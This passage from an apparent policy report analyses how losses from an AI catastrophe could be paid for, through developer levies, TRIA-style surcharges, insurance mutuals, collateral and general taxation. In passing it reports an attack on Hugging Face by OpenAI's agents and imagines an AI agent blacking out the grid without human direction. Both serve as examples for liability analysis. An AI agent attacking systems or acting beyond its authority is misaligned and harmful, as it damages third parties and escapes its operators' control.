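How much a levy could recover might depend more on the cause of the catastrophe than on its size. If people blamed one developer's carelessness, its customers could switch to a competitor, and the industry's total revenue might hardly fall. If the cause was a weakness in every advanced model, customers would have no safe model to switch to. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), three companies supply the models behind more than 80 percent of business deployments.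 An order that stopped those three from selling would therefore remove most of the levy base.

Some customers could also leave because of the levy. A developer that passed on a 23 percent charge would lose business to cheaper Chinese models, or to models that companies can download and run themselves. Electricity customers in Japan had no such choice for the first few years after Fukushima.

### Would the government charge its own champions?

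Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, argued that a government cannot credibly promise to refuse a bailout to a critical sector or relief to disaster victims. If developers expect a rescue, they have less reason to be careful, and a levy that Congress might waive does little to restore that incentive.

A waiver would have influential supporters. Amazon and Google each own more than $100 billion of Anthropic's shares. The public has also owned some since November, so a levy would reduce the value of ordinary people's investments. Officials might also argue that charging American developers would help China catch up, and this would be most persuasive just after a catastrophe had weakened those developers.

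But politicians might not side with the developers. The FDIC charged the country's most important banks for the 2023 failures, and an angry public might demand more from AI companies than they could pay. Selective treatment may be the greater danger. If officials could choose whom to charge, a developer's bill might depend on how well it got on with the administration. Anthropic, for example, clashed with the Pentagon over military use of its models earlier in 2026, according to *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026). A fixed formula would prevent such favoritism, but it would also prevent officials from sparing a company that the country really did need.

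### Proposals under which developers pay

Several researchers have tried to get around the judgment-proof problem by charging developers before a catastrophe, while they can still pay. The law professor Gabriel Weil proposed in 2024 that courts award punitive damages for smaller accidents that suggest a risk of much larger ones. Under his plan, a court could have treated the Hugging Face attack as a warning and ordered OpenAI to pay far more than the damage the attack caused. The developer would only have to be solvent after the smaller accident, but the plan doesn't work unless such an accident comes before the catastrophe. Trout objects that such awards might be unconstitutional, and that juries would have to guess how closely the two risks were related.

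Trout's own plan is a compulsory government insurance program. Developers would pay a fee for each large training run, based on the computing power it uses and on a survey of experts about the risk. If the experts put the chance of a $500 billion disaster at 1 in 1,000, a fee equal to the expected loss would be $500 million. The survey would include developers, who know the most about their own models but would want to understate the danger. It would therefore reward answers that turn out to be more common than respondents predicted, a method meant to encourage honesty. The government could also leave out a developer's own answers when setting that developer's fee.

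A developer only needs to be solvent when it trains the model, which is a much safer assumption than solvency after a disaster. But honest experts can still be wrong. If they estimated a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe and the true chance were 1 in 10,000, the fee would be ten times too high. Trout also recommends spending the fees on safety research. That might prevent a catastrophe, but it would leave no fund to pay for one, so taxpayers would advance the money, as they do under TRIA.

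In another paper, *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, Trout (2024) proposed liability rules for AI modeled on those for nuclear power. Developers alone would be liable for certain catastrophes, whether or not they were at fault. The law would cap their liability and require them to insure it. Trout reasons that a company can't pay more than it has, so a cap does no harm if it is well above the company's assets and insurance covers the difference. He doubts that raising the cap much above $200 billion would make developers any more careful.

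That reasoning is already out of date. Anthropic's cash alone now exceeds $200 billion, so a cap at that level could reduce what it would pay. There also isn't enough insurance. By mid-2026, insurers had filed 2,369 exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies across 49 states, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. Trout and his later co-authors hope for coverage "in the billions" for businesses by 2030, which would be real progress but far less than $50 billion. Nuclear programs are a modest model too. The three layers of the Paris Convention, an international nuclear liability treaty, total at least about €1.5 billion, based on figures in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026).

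More recent proposals would have developers insure one another. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, recommends a single specialized insurer for catastrophic AI risks, preferably a mutual, which its policyholders own. He would not let a developer meet an insurance requirement through a captive, an insurer that the developer itself owns. This makes sense because a captive with little capital beyond its parent's would fail along with it. Trout and colleagues also suggest a mutual for developers, alongside a government backstop and catastrophe bonds, whose buyers lose their money if a disaster happens. Trout has an interest in the idea because he now works for a company that sells AI insurance, but two of his co-authors work for OpenAI and Anthropic, which would have to pay for it.

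Benjamin Gil Friedman's *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (2025), which Trout cites, proposes instead that the responsible developer pay what it can and the other developers share the rest. Congress could collect their share as a retrospective premium, as it would from reactor owners under Price-Anderson. Both this scheme and a mutual that calls on its members after a loss depend on most developers surviving.

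That assumption is riskier for AI because there are far fewer developers than reactors. Losing one reactor reduces the American nuclear pool by about 1 percent. If five developers had each promised $10 billion, the failure of one would reduce the pool by 20 percent, and the developer that caused the catastrophe would be the most likely to fail.

### Securing the money in advance

Congress could make developers guarantee part of the levy before anything went wrong. The options protect against different failures.

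| Arrangement | One developer fails | The whole industry fails | The government is reluctant to collect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collateral | Treasury keeps the collateral | Works if it is cash or Treasury securities | Officials could return it |
| Letter of credit | A bank pays | Works if the bank is sound | Officials could decline to claim |
| Partial pre-funding | The fund pays up to its balance | The fund pays up to its balance | Developers have already paid |
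| Bonds repaid from a levy | Other developers repay | Investors or a guarantor lose | Canceling the levy means a default |

Collateral is the strongest protection if it keeps its value. A developer's own shares, chips or models would lose much of their value in the catastrophe that made Treasury need them. Anthropic could set aside $50 billion of Treasury securities, about a fifth of its cash, and still earn the interest. OpenAI would have to raise money from investors to do the same, and a startup could not do it. Requiring the same amount from every developer would favor the richest, so the amount should probably depend on how dangerous a company's models are.

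Developers could instead provide letters of credit, which the NRC already accepts from reactor owners. At a fee of 1 percent a year, a $10 billion letter would cost a developer $100 million annually. But federal rules generally limit what a national bank can risk on one customer to 15 percent of its capital, or somewhat more with good collateral. A group of banks could share a $10 billion letter, but they would probably struggle to provide $50 billion for each of several developers. They might also demand collateral, which the developer could just as well have given to Treasury.

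Partial pre-funding spreads the cost over time. A 3 percent levy starting now would raise almost $10 billion in three years at current revenue, leaving about $40 billion to collect after a $50 billion catastrophe. Like a terrorism fund, an AI fund would start empty, but it would grow with the industry, and contributions would be largest when developers were richest.

Bonds like Florida's solve the narrower problem of getting money to victims quickly. If investors accepted 4 percent interest for 30 years, a levy that raised $3.24 billion a year could support about $56 billion of bonds. After an AI catastrophe, investors might well want 8 percent, and the levy would then support only $36 billion. If revenue also halved, the figure would be $18 billion. Treasury could guarantee the bonds to keep the rate down, but then taxpayers would bear the risk that the industry never recovered.

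None of these arrangements could secure $500 billion. They would work best for a catastrophe costing tens of billions of dollars, which the strongest developers might be able to pay for anyway. The main gain would come from companies like OpenAI that have high revenue but large losses.

### Would developers watch each other?

Sharing the cost of a catastrophe would give AI developers the same reason as reactor owners to care about each other's safety. In the earlier example, a developer skipped a test that cost $300 million because $300 million of the expected saving would have gone to people it could not compensate. Under Friedman's rule, its competitors would owe that money, so the test would save them $300 million in expected costs. It would also save the developer $200 million. Together they would want the test to go ahead, because their combined saving of $500 million exceeds its cost.

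A levy at the same rate for every developer would give each one too little reason to prevent losses. If five equal developers shared every loss, one that spent $300 million on a test that prevented $500 million in losses would save itself only $100 million. Each would therefore prefer to let the others be careful. A small developer with a dangerous model and little revenue would have the least to lose, because larger competitors would pay almost the whole bill. Friedman's rule is better because the company responsible for the loss pays first, until it has nothing left.

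After Three Mile Island, American nuclear operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to monitor each other. It inspects plants and shares good practice. According to Trout's account of the nuclear precedent, the institute once took warnings that a company's managers had ignored to its board and the NRC, and the chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs. Trout credits the institute's success to peer pressure, a shared dependence on public trust and the constant threat of regulation. It is hard to tell how much the shared premium added, because nobody has ever had to pay it.

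AI developers would find it harder to set up an institute like the reactor owners'. Most reactor owners did not compete for the same customers when their institute began, but OpenAI and Anthropic do. Their training methods are also trade secrets. A developer could use an inspection to learn from a competitor or slow it down, and an agreement among competitors to delay their models could break antitrust law. Independent inspectors would avoid some of these problems. Anthropic has agreed to let outside evaluators work inside the company, although Mowshowitz reads its filing as saying that it won't slow development unless the whole industry does.

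Inspectors would also need some power over the companies they inspect. A mutual could raise a careless member's premium or refuse to cover its next model. If the law required coverage before a developer could train or sell an advanced model, that refusal would stop the project. Without such a law, the careless developer could leave the mutual, and the careful members would still have to pay the levy.

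## Recovering the cost of an AI catastrophe from a wider group

TRIA's surcharge falls on commercial policyholders across the country, so recoupment does not depend on the solvency of whoever caused the loss. A similar levy could repay the cost of an AI catastrophe even if the developer responsible had gone bankrupt or the whole AI industry had collapsed. But the present Act would pay for few AI catastrophes, and a broader law would charge many people who did little to create the danger.

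### When the present Act would pay

Suppose an AI system helps to black out a large part of the country's electricity grid. The Act would apply to the losses only if one or more individuals had tried to coerce the population or the government, and if an eligible policy covered those losses.

If terrorists used the system to find weaknesses in the grid's software and then attacked it, the Treasury Secretary could certify the attack, because the Act does not restrict certification to particular weapons. A criminal gang that used the same system to extort money from power companies would probably not qualify, because it wanted a ransom rather than a change in policy. Identifying the attackers might also take months. The American Academy of Actuaries warned the Federal Insurance Office that doubts about attackers' identity and status would leave "a great deal of uncertainty" about whether TRIA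 applied.

If a power company's own AI system shut down the grid by mistake, the Treasury Secretary could not properly certify the blackout as an act of terrorism, because nobody would have tried to coerce anyone.

The hardest case is an AI agent that attacks the grid without human direction. A certified act of terrorism must be committed by an individual, and the U.S. Treasury's text of the Act defines "person" to include companies and governments but does not define "individual". In *Mohamad v. Palestinian Authority* (2012), the Supreme Court read "individual" in a law on torture to mean a human being. In *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), a federal appeals court read the word the same way in patent law and held that an AI system could not be an inventor. If the Act is read the same way, an AI system cannot commit a certified act, even if it makes demands of the government. The developer's carelessness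 would not qualify either, because carelessness is not an effort to coerce. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents would have failed this test however much damage it had done.

Courts cannot review certifications, so a Secretary who wanted to help could stretch the definition. But insurers cannot set prices or buy reinsurance assuming that a future Secretary will do this.

### What AI exclusions would remove

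Certification would not help a business whose policy excluded the loss. Because terrorism cover only has to match the rest of the policy, an exclusion that applies to other losses can apply to terrorism too. Lloyd's of London made this argument to the Federal Insurance Office about nuclear and biological losses, which policies typically exclude whether or not terrorists cause them. An AI exclusion would work the same way, and Treasury would not share the excluded losses.

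Until recently, most insurance policies did not mention AI. Insurers are now adding explicit terms, more often to exclude AI losses than to cover them, according to the law firm Fenwick. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which writes standard policy forms, introduced three optional exclusions for general liability insurance. They define generative AI as a machine-based learning system, trained on data, that can create content or responses, according to Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*. This definition is broad enough to include the language models that today's agents run on. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) describes how the forms differ.

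| ISO form | Losses from generative AI that it excludes |
|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury such as defamation |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage from products and completed work |

State regulators had approved more than 80 percent of insurers' requests to exclude AI losses by April 2026, according to a press report cited in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS. More than 60 insurance groups had filed requests. One of them, W.R. Berkley, proposed to exclude any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a policyholder could lose cover because the person suing it mentioned AI. But insurers might not use the exclusions that regulators approve. AIG, for example, says it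 has no current plans to do so.

CSIS also reproduces a table of 14 AI risks and eight kinds of insurance, in which 90 of the 112 combinations have no cover. This count overstates the gap, because a business needs only one of its policies to cover a loss. Liability policies still covered losses including bodily injury and damage to physical property, which could account for much of the cost of a catastrophe.

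The ISO forms apply only to liability insurance, which pays when someone sues the policyholder. If an AI-assisted attack burned down a factory, the owner would claim on its property insurance. Injured employees would claim workers' compensation, which has no policy limit and must cover terrorism. Liability lines brought in about $105 billion of the $289.7 billion in 2025 premiums that the Federal Insurance Office breaks down by line, so even if every insurer adopted the ISO forms, almost two-thirds of the market by premium would be unaffected. The companies most likely to lose cover are those that victims would sue, including AI developers and businesses that use their models.

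Older exclusions could matter more in a blackout, because many businesses would lose income without any physical damage and would try to claim on their cyber insurance. The broker Aon told the Federal Insurance Office that insurers increasingly exclude or tightly limit cyber losses from widespread infrastructure failure and from serious attacks by foreign states.

Congress could override AI exclusions, as it did with terrorism exclusions in 2002. TRIA voided existing exclusions, and an insurer could restore one only if the customer agreed in writing or did not pay the extra premium for terrorism cover. Insurers accepted this in return for federal help with very large losses, and they would presumably want the same for AI.

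### Four ways to spread the bill

Suppose Congress passes a law covering AI catastrophes, and Treasury pays out $50 billion under it and wants the money back within five years. Ignoring interest, Treasury must collect $10 billion a year. The table compares three levies with general taxation, under which Treasury would not try to recover the money from any particular group.

| Levy base | Approximate yearly size | Charge needed | Would the catastrophe shrink it? | Did the payers create the risk? | Is there a way to collect it? |
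|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial insurance premiums | $327 billion | 3.1% | Slightly | Mostly not | Yes, through TRIA |
| Business spending on AI | $75 billion (assumed) | 13.3% | Severely | In part | No |
| AI chips and cloud computing | $300 billion (assumed) | 3.3% | Chips severely, cloud less | In part | Partly, through customs |
| Federal taxes | Over $5 trillion | 0.2% | With the economy | Mostly not | Yes |

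Both assumed figures are rough. OpenAI and Anthropic together take in about $108 billion a year, but that includes revenue from consumers and foreign customers and excludes other companies' sales of AI to American businesses. Anthropic alone has $69.8 billion in computing commitments due within 12 months, so $300 billion for the whole American computing market is plausible.

A surcharge on commercial insurance would be the easiest levy to start, because insurers already have rules for collecting it. Businesses in every industry buy this insurance, often because they have to, so the collapse of AI companies would hardly reduce the premiums available to surcharge. A deep recession would reduce them more, since a quarter of the premiums are for workers' compensation, which insurers price by payroll.

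But premiums are a poor measure of responsibility for an AI catastrophe. Roofing is dangerous, so a roofing company pays far more for workers' compensation insurance, relative to its wages, than a software company does. It could easily owe a larger surcharge than a software company of the same size that uses AI all day. The surcharge is easier to defend for terrorism, where no industry is an obvious candidate to pay.

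A fee on business use of AI would charge those who benefit from the technology, but it would work much like a levy on developers' revenue. If a business buys $100 of AI services and the fee adds $13, it makes little difference whether the law requires the buyer or the seller to pay it. Neither charge would raise any money if regulators took the models off the market. A fee on use does have the advantage that customers would still pay it after switching from a failed developer to a competitor. The government could require AI companies to add the fee to their invoices, as insurers add TRIA's surcharge to premiums, but a business that ran a free model on its own computers would not pay it.

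A charge on chips and cloud computing would reach that business too, when it bought or rented the hardware. There are few large sellers, and customs officers could collect the charge on imported chips. But chip sales depend on companies building new data centers, which might stop as soon as the catastrophe happened. Demand for ordinary cloud services would last longer because hospitals would still need their records and shops their websites. Including those services would make the revenue more reliable, but customers whose computing had nothing to do with AI would also have to pay.

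The main difficulty in choosing who pays the surcharge is that the companies most closely connected with AI have the strongest obligation to pay, but a catastrophe would also damage their income the most.

General taxation avoids that problem and would need no new collection system. Individual income tax also accounts for what people can afford, which an insurance surcharge does not. But AI companies and their customers would pay no more than anyone else with the same income. For a loss in the tens of billions, a charge on AI computing, with general taxation covering any shortfall, looks fairer than a surcharge on every business's insurance. The main argument for the insurance surcharge is that Treasury already has rules for it.

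### Should the public repay developers' losses?

The main objection to all four options is that the public would repay a loss that AI developers had caused. Developers would keep the profits from taking risks in good years, but other people would pay most of the cost of a disaster. Developers would therefore have less reason to be careful, as they would if they expected a bailout. This objection applies less to TRIA because the prospect of a surcharge on insurance does not make terrorists more likely to attack.

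One reply is that developers could pay a first layer of the loss, and the public would pay only the rest. CSIS describes a plan from a July 2026 report by 37 authors, including staff of insurers, brokers and AI companies. The first $500 million or so would come from private sources, and the next layer would come from an industry pool in the low tens of billions of dollars. The federal government would backstop both.

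Suppose the pool held $20 billion. After a $50 billion catastrophe, private sources and the pool would pay $20.5 billion, leaving the public to cover $29.5 billion. A 3 percent surcharge on commercial insurance could raise that in about three years. After a $500 billion catastrophe, private sources and the pool would cover only 4 percent, so the objection would be almost as strong as before.

The first layer in this plan is also far too small for the richest developers. Anthropic has more than $200 billion, and it should not keep most of that while a roofing company repays Treasury. Friedman's rule would use that money first. In an article for Lawfare, he suggests dividing the other developers' share by each company's risk, based on factors such as its computing use, model size and AI revenue. The public could then pay only the losses that the industry could not cover.

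### Suing the developer afterward

If the government had a right of subrogation like the one in TRIA, it could also bring the victims' claims against the developer. TRIA preserves the full liability of anyone who knowingly takes part in an attack. If terrorists misused a developer's model, the developer would not normally be a knowing participant, so the government would probably have to rely on ordinary claims such as negligence.

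Subrogation gives Treasury no better claim than the victim had. According to CSIS, OpenAI's standard terms limit what it owes a business customer to the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months. If a customer had paid $2 million in that period and lost $300 million, Treasury could recover at most $2 million for that customer's loss, assuming the limit held up in court. The limit would not bind victims who had no contract with OpenAI, but Treasury would still have to prove OpenAI was legally at fault for their losses.

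If Treasury reimbursed the developer's own liability insurer, it might lose the right to sue the developer for causing the catastrophe. Under subrogation, Treasury would take over the insurer's rights, and insurance law generally stops insurers from suing their policyholders over the losses they insured. A law for AI should therefore give the government its own claim against the developer as well as a right of subrogation. It should also specify whether victims with uncompensated losses are paid before the government.

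Lawsuits would recover little from a bankrupt developer, so Treasury would need a levy or taxes to cover the rest. The public would bear part of the loss, but the developer's shareholders would already have lost everything.

### Proposals for AI and cyber backstops

CSIS recommends that Congress prepare a federal backstop for AI, but first collect data on AI incidents to judge how large the program should be. It prefers the Price-Anderson model to TRIA, partly because the July 2026 industry report warned that TRIA works as a subsidy and cited evidence that it encourages risk-taking. *Government-Backed Insurance for Artificial Intelligence Technologies*, a law review article, also takes Price-Anderson as its model. The CSIS study also recommends independent checks on AI systems, and its sponsor, Fathom, is a nonprofit that promotes them.

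An AI backstop could not use TRIA's definition of terrorism, which would exclude accidents and probably autonomous agents. CSIS wants Congress to specify in advance which kinds of model failure qualify, how large the losses must be and who certifies them. CSIS cites the NotPetya cyberattack of 2017 as a warning. The drug company Merck and its insurers fought over about $1.4 billion of losses from the attack because the insurers said an exclusion for acts of war applied. They settled in January 2024, the day before New Jersey's highest court was due to hear the case.

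Some experts doubt that AI needs a backstop. The law professors Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey argue that existing policies already pay some AI claims and that a specialist market will develop, as it did for cyber insurance. CSIS replies that if they are right, the government would never have to pay, so the backstop would cost nothing. This reply understates the cost, because a free federal promise can be worth a lot even in years without a claim, as GAO's estimates for terrorism show.

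The debate about cyberattacks is further along. In 2022 GAO recommended that Treasury and the federal cybersecurity agency jointly assess whether catastrophic cyberattacks justify a federal insurance program. In June 2026 the Federal Insurance Office said it was still monitoring the market and that catastrophic cyber risk needed further evaluation, but it did not recommend a new program. The office and the National Science Foundation are supporting plans for two research centers that would improve models of terrorism and cyber losses.

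The comments to the office show why progress is slow. State insurance regulators saw no general shortage of cyber cover like the shortage of terrorism cover after September 11, and a trade group for property insurers said private companies were already developing solutions. AEGIS, which insures utilities, and BOMA, which represents owners of commercial buildings, wanted any federal response to cyber risk to be separate from TRIA. So did FDD, which pointed out that most cyber incidents companies experience probably cannot count as terrorism.

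The existing program might pay little even for a certified cyberattack. One of the office's models, covering 61 insurers, simulates a ransomware attack on a widely used operating system. The annual chance of losses exceeding the program's $200 million trigger was between 1 in 100 and 1 in 50. Even then, some of the insurers might receive nothing because their deductibles are so large.

A separate cyber program would also need a wide levy base. Eligible cyber premiums were only $5.7 billion in 2025, so recovering $50 billion from them in five years would take a surcharge of about 175 percent. *Federal Cyber Insurance Backstop* (Business Executives for National Security, 2024) proposes a program like Pool Re, Britain's terrorism insurance pool, that would cost taxpayers nothing overall. It also suggests merging federal catastrophe programs, including those for terrorism and floods, into a single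 pool. That would spread each loss more widely, but people who insure against floods might have to pay for a cyberattack.

The Council on Foreign Relations paper *Creating a Federally Sponsored Cyber Insurance Program* proposes the broadest of these plans. It would extend TRIA's program to all catastrophic cyberattacks, including those by criminals, foreign states and unidentified attackers. This would remove the need to prove coercion, and an attack by an AI agent might well qualify. Participating companies would have to buy a minimum amount of insurance. Accidents that did not involve a cyberattack, such as a medical model giving thousands of patients the wrong treatment, would need a different program.

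### How large a loss could a levy repay?

The table shows how much debt a 10 percent charge could repay over 30 years if the government borrowed at 4 percent. The assumed size of each base is the same as before. For taxes, a 10 percent charge means raising an extra $500 billion a year.

| Levy base | Debt repaid if the base stays the same ($ billions) | Debt repaid if the base halves |
|---|---|---|
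| Business spending on AI | 130 | 65 |
| AI chips and cloud computing | 519 | 259 |
| Commercial insurance premiums | 565 | 283 |
| Federal taxes | 8,650 | 4,320 |

Ten percent is a generous assumption for the narrower levies. At the 3 percent that TRIA allows for discretionary surcharges, a levy on commercial insurance could repay only about $170 billion. Growth would raise all of these figures, and higher interest rates would lower them. With interest at 8 percent, the extra taxes could repay about $5.6 trillion instead of $8.65 trillion.

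On these assumptions, a levy on AI, computing or insurance stops being realistic at a loss of about $500 billion, or at a smaller loss if the catastrophe shrinks the base. General taxation could repay much more, but it too would probably fall short at a loss between $4 trillion and $9 trillion. For comparison, Congress provided roughly $4.6 trillion in response to the COVID-19 pandemic. It borrowed most of the money and created no special levy to recover it.

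If losses exceeded about $10 trillion, probably no useful levy base would remain. The government might still pay victims by borrowing or creating money, but it could not expect to recover the cost from people who had escaped the disaster, because most taxpayers would have suffered losses themselves and would largely be paying for their own compensation.
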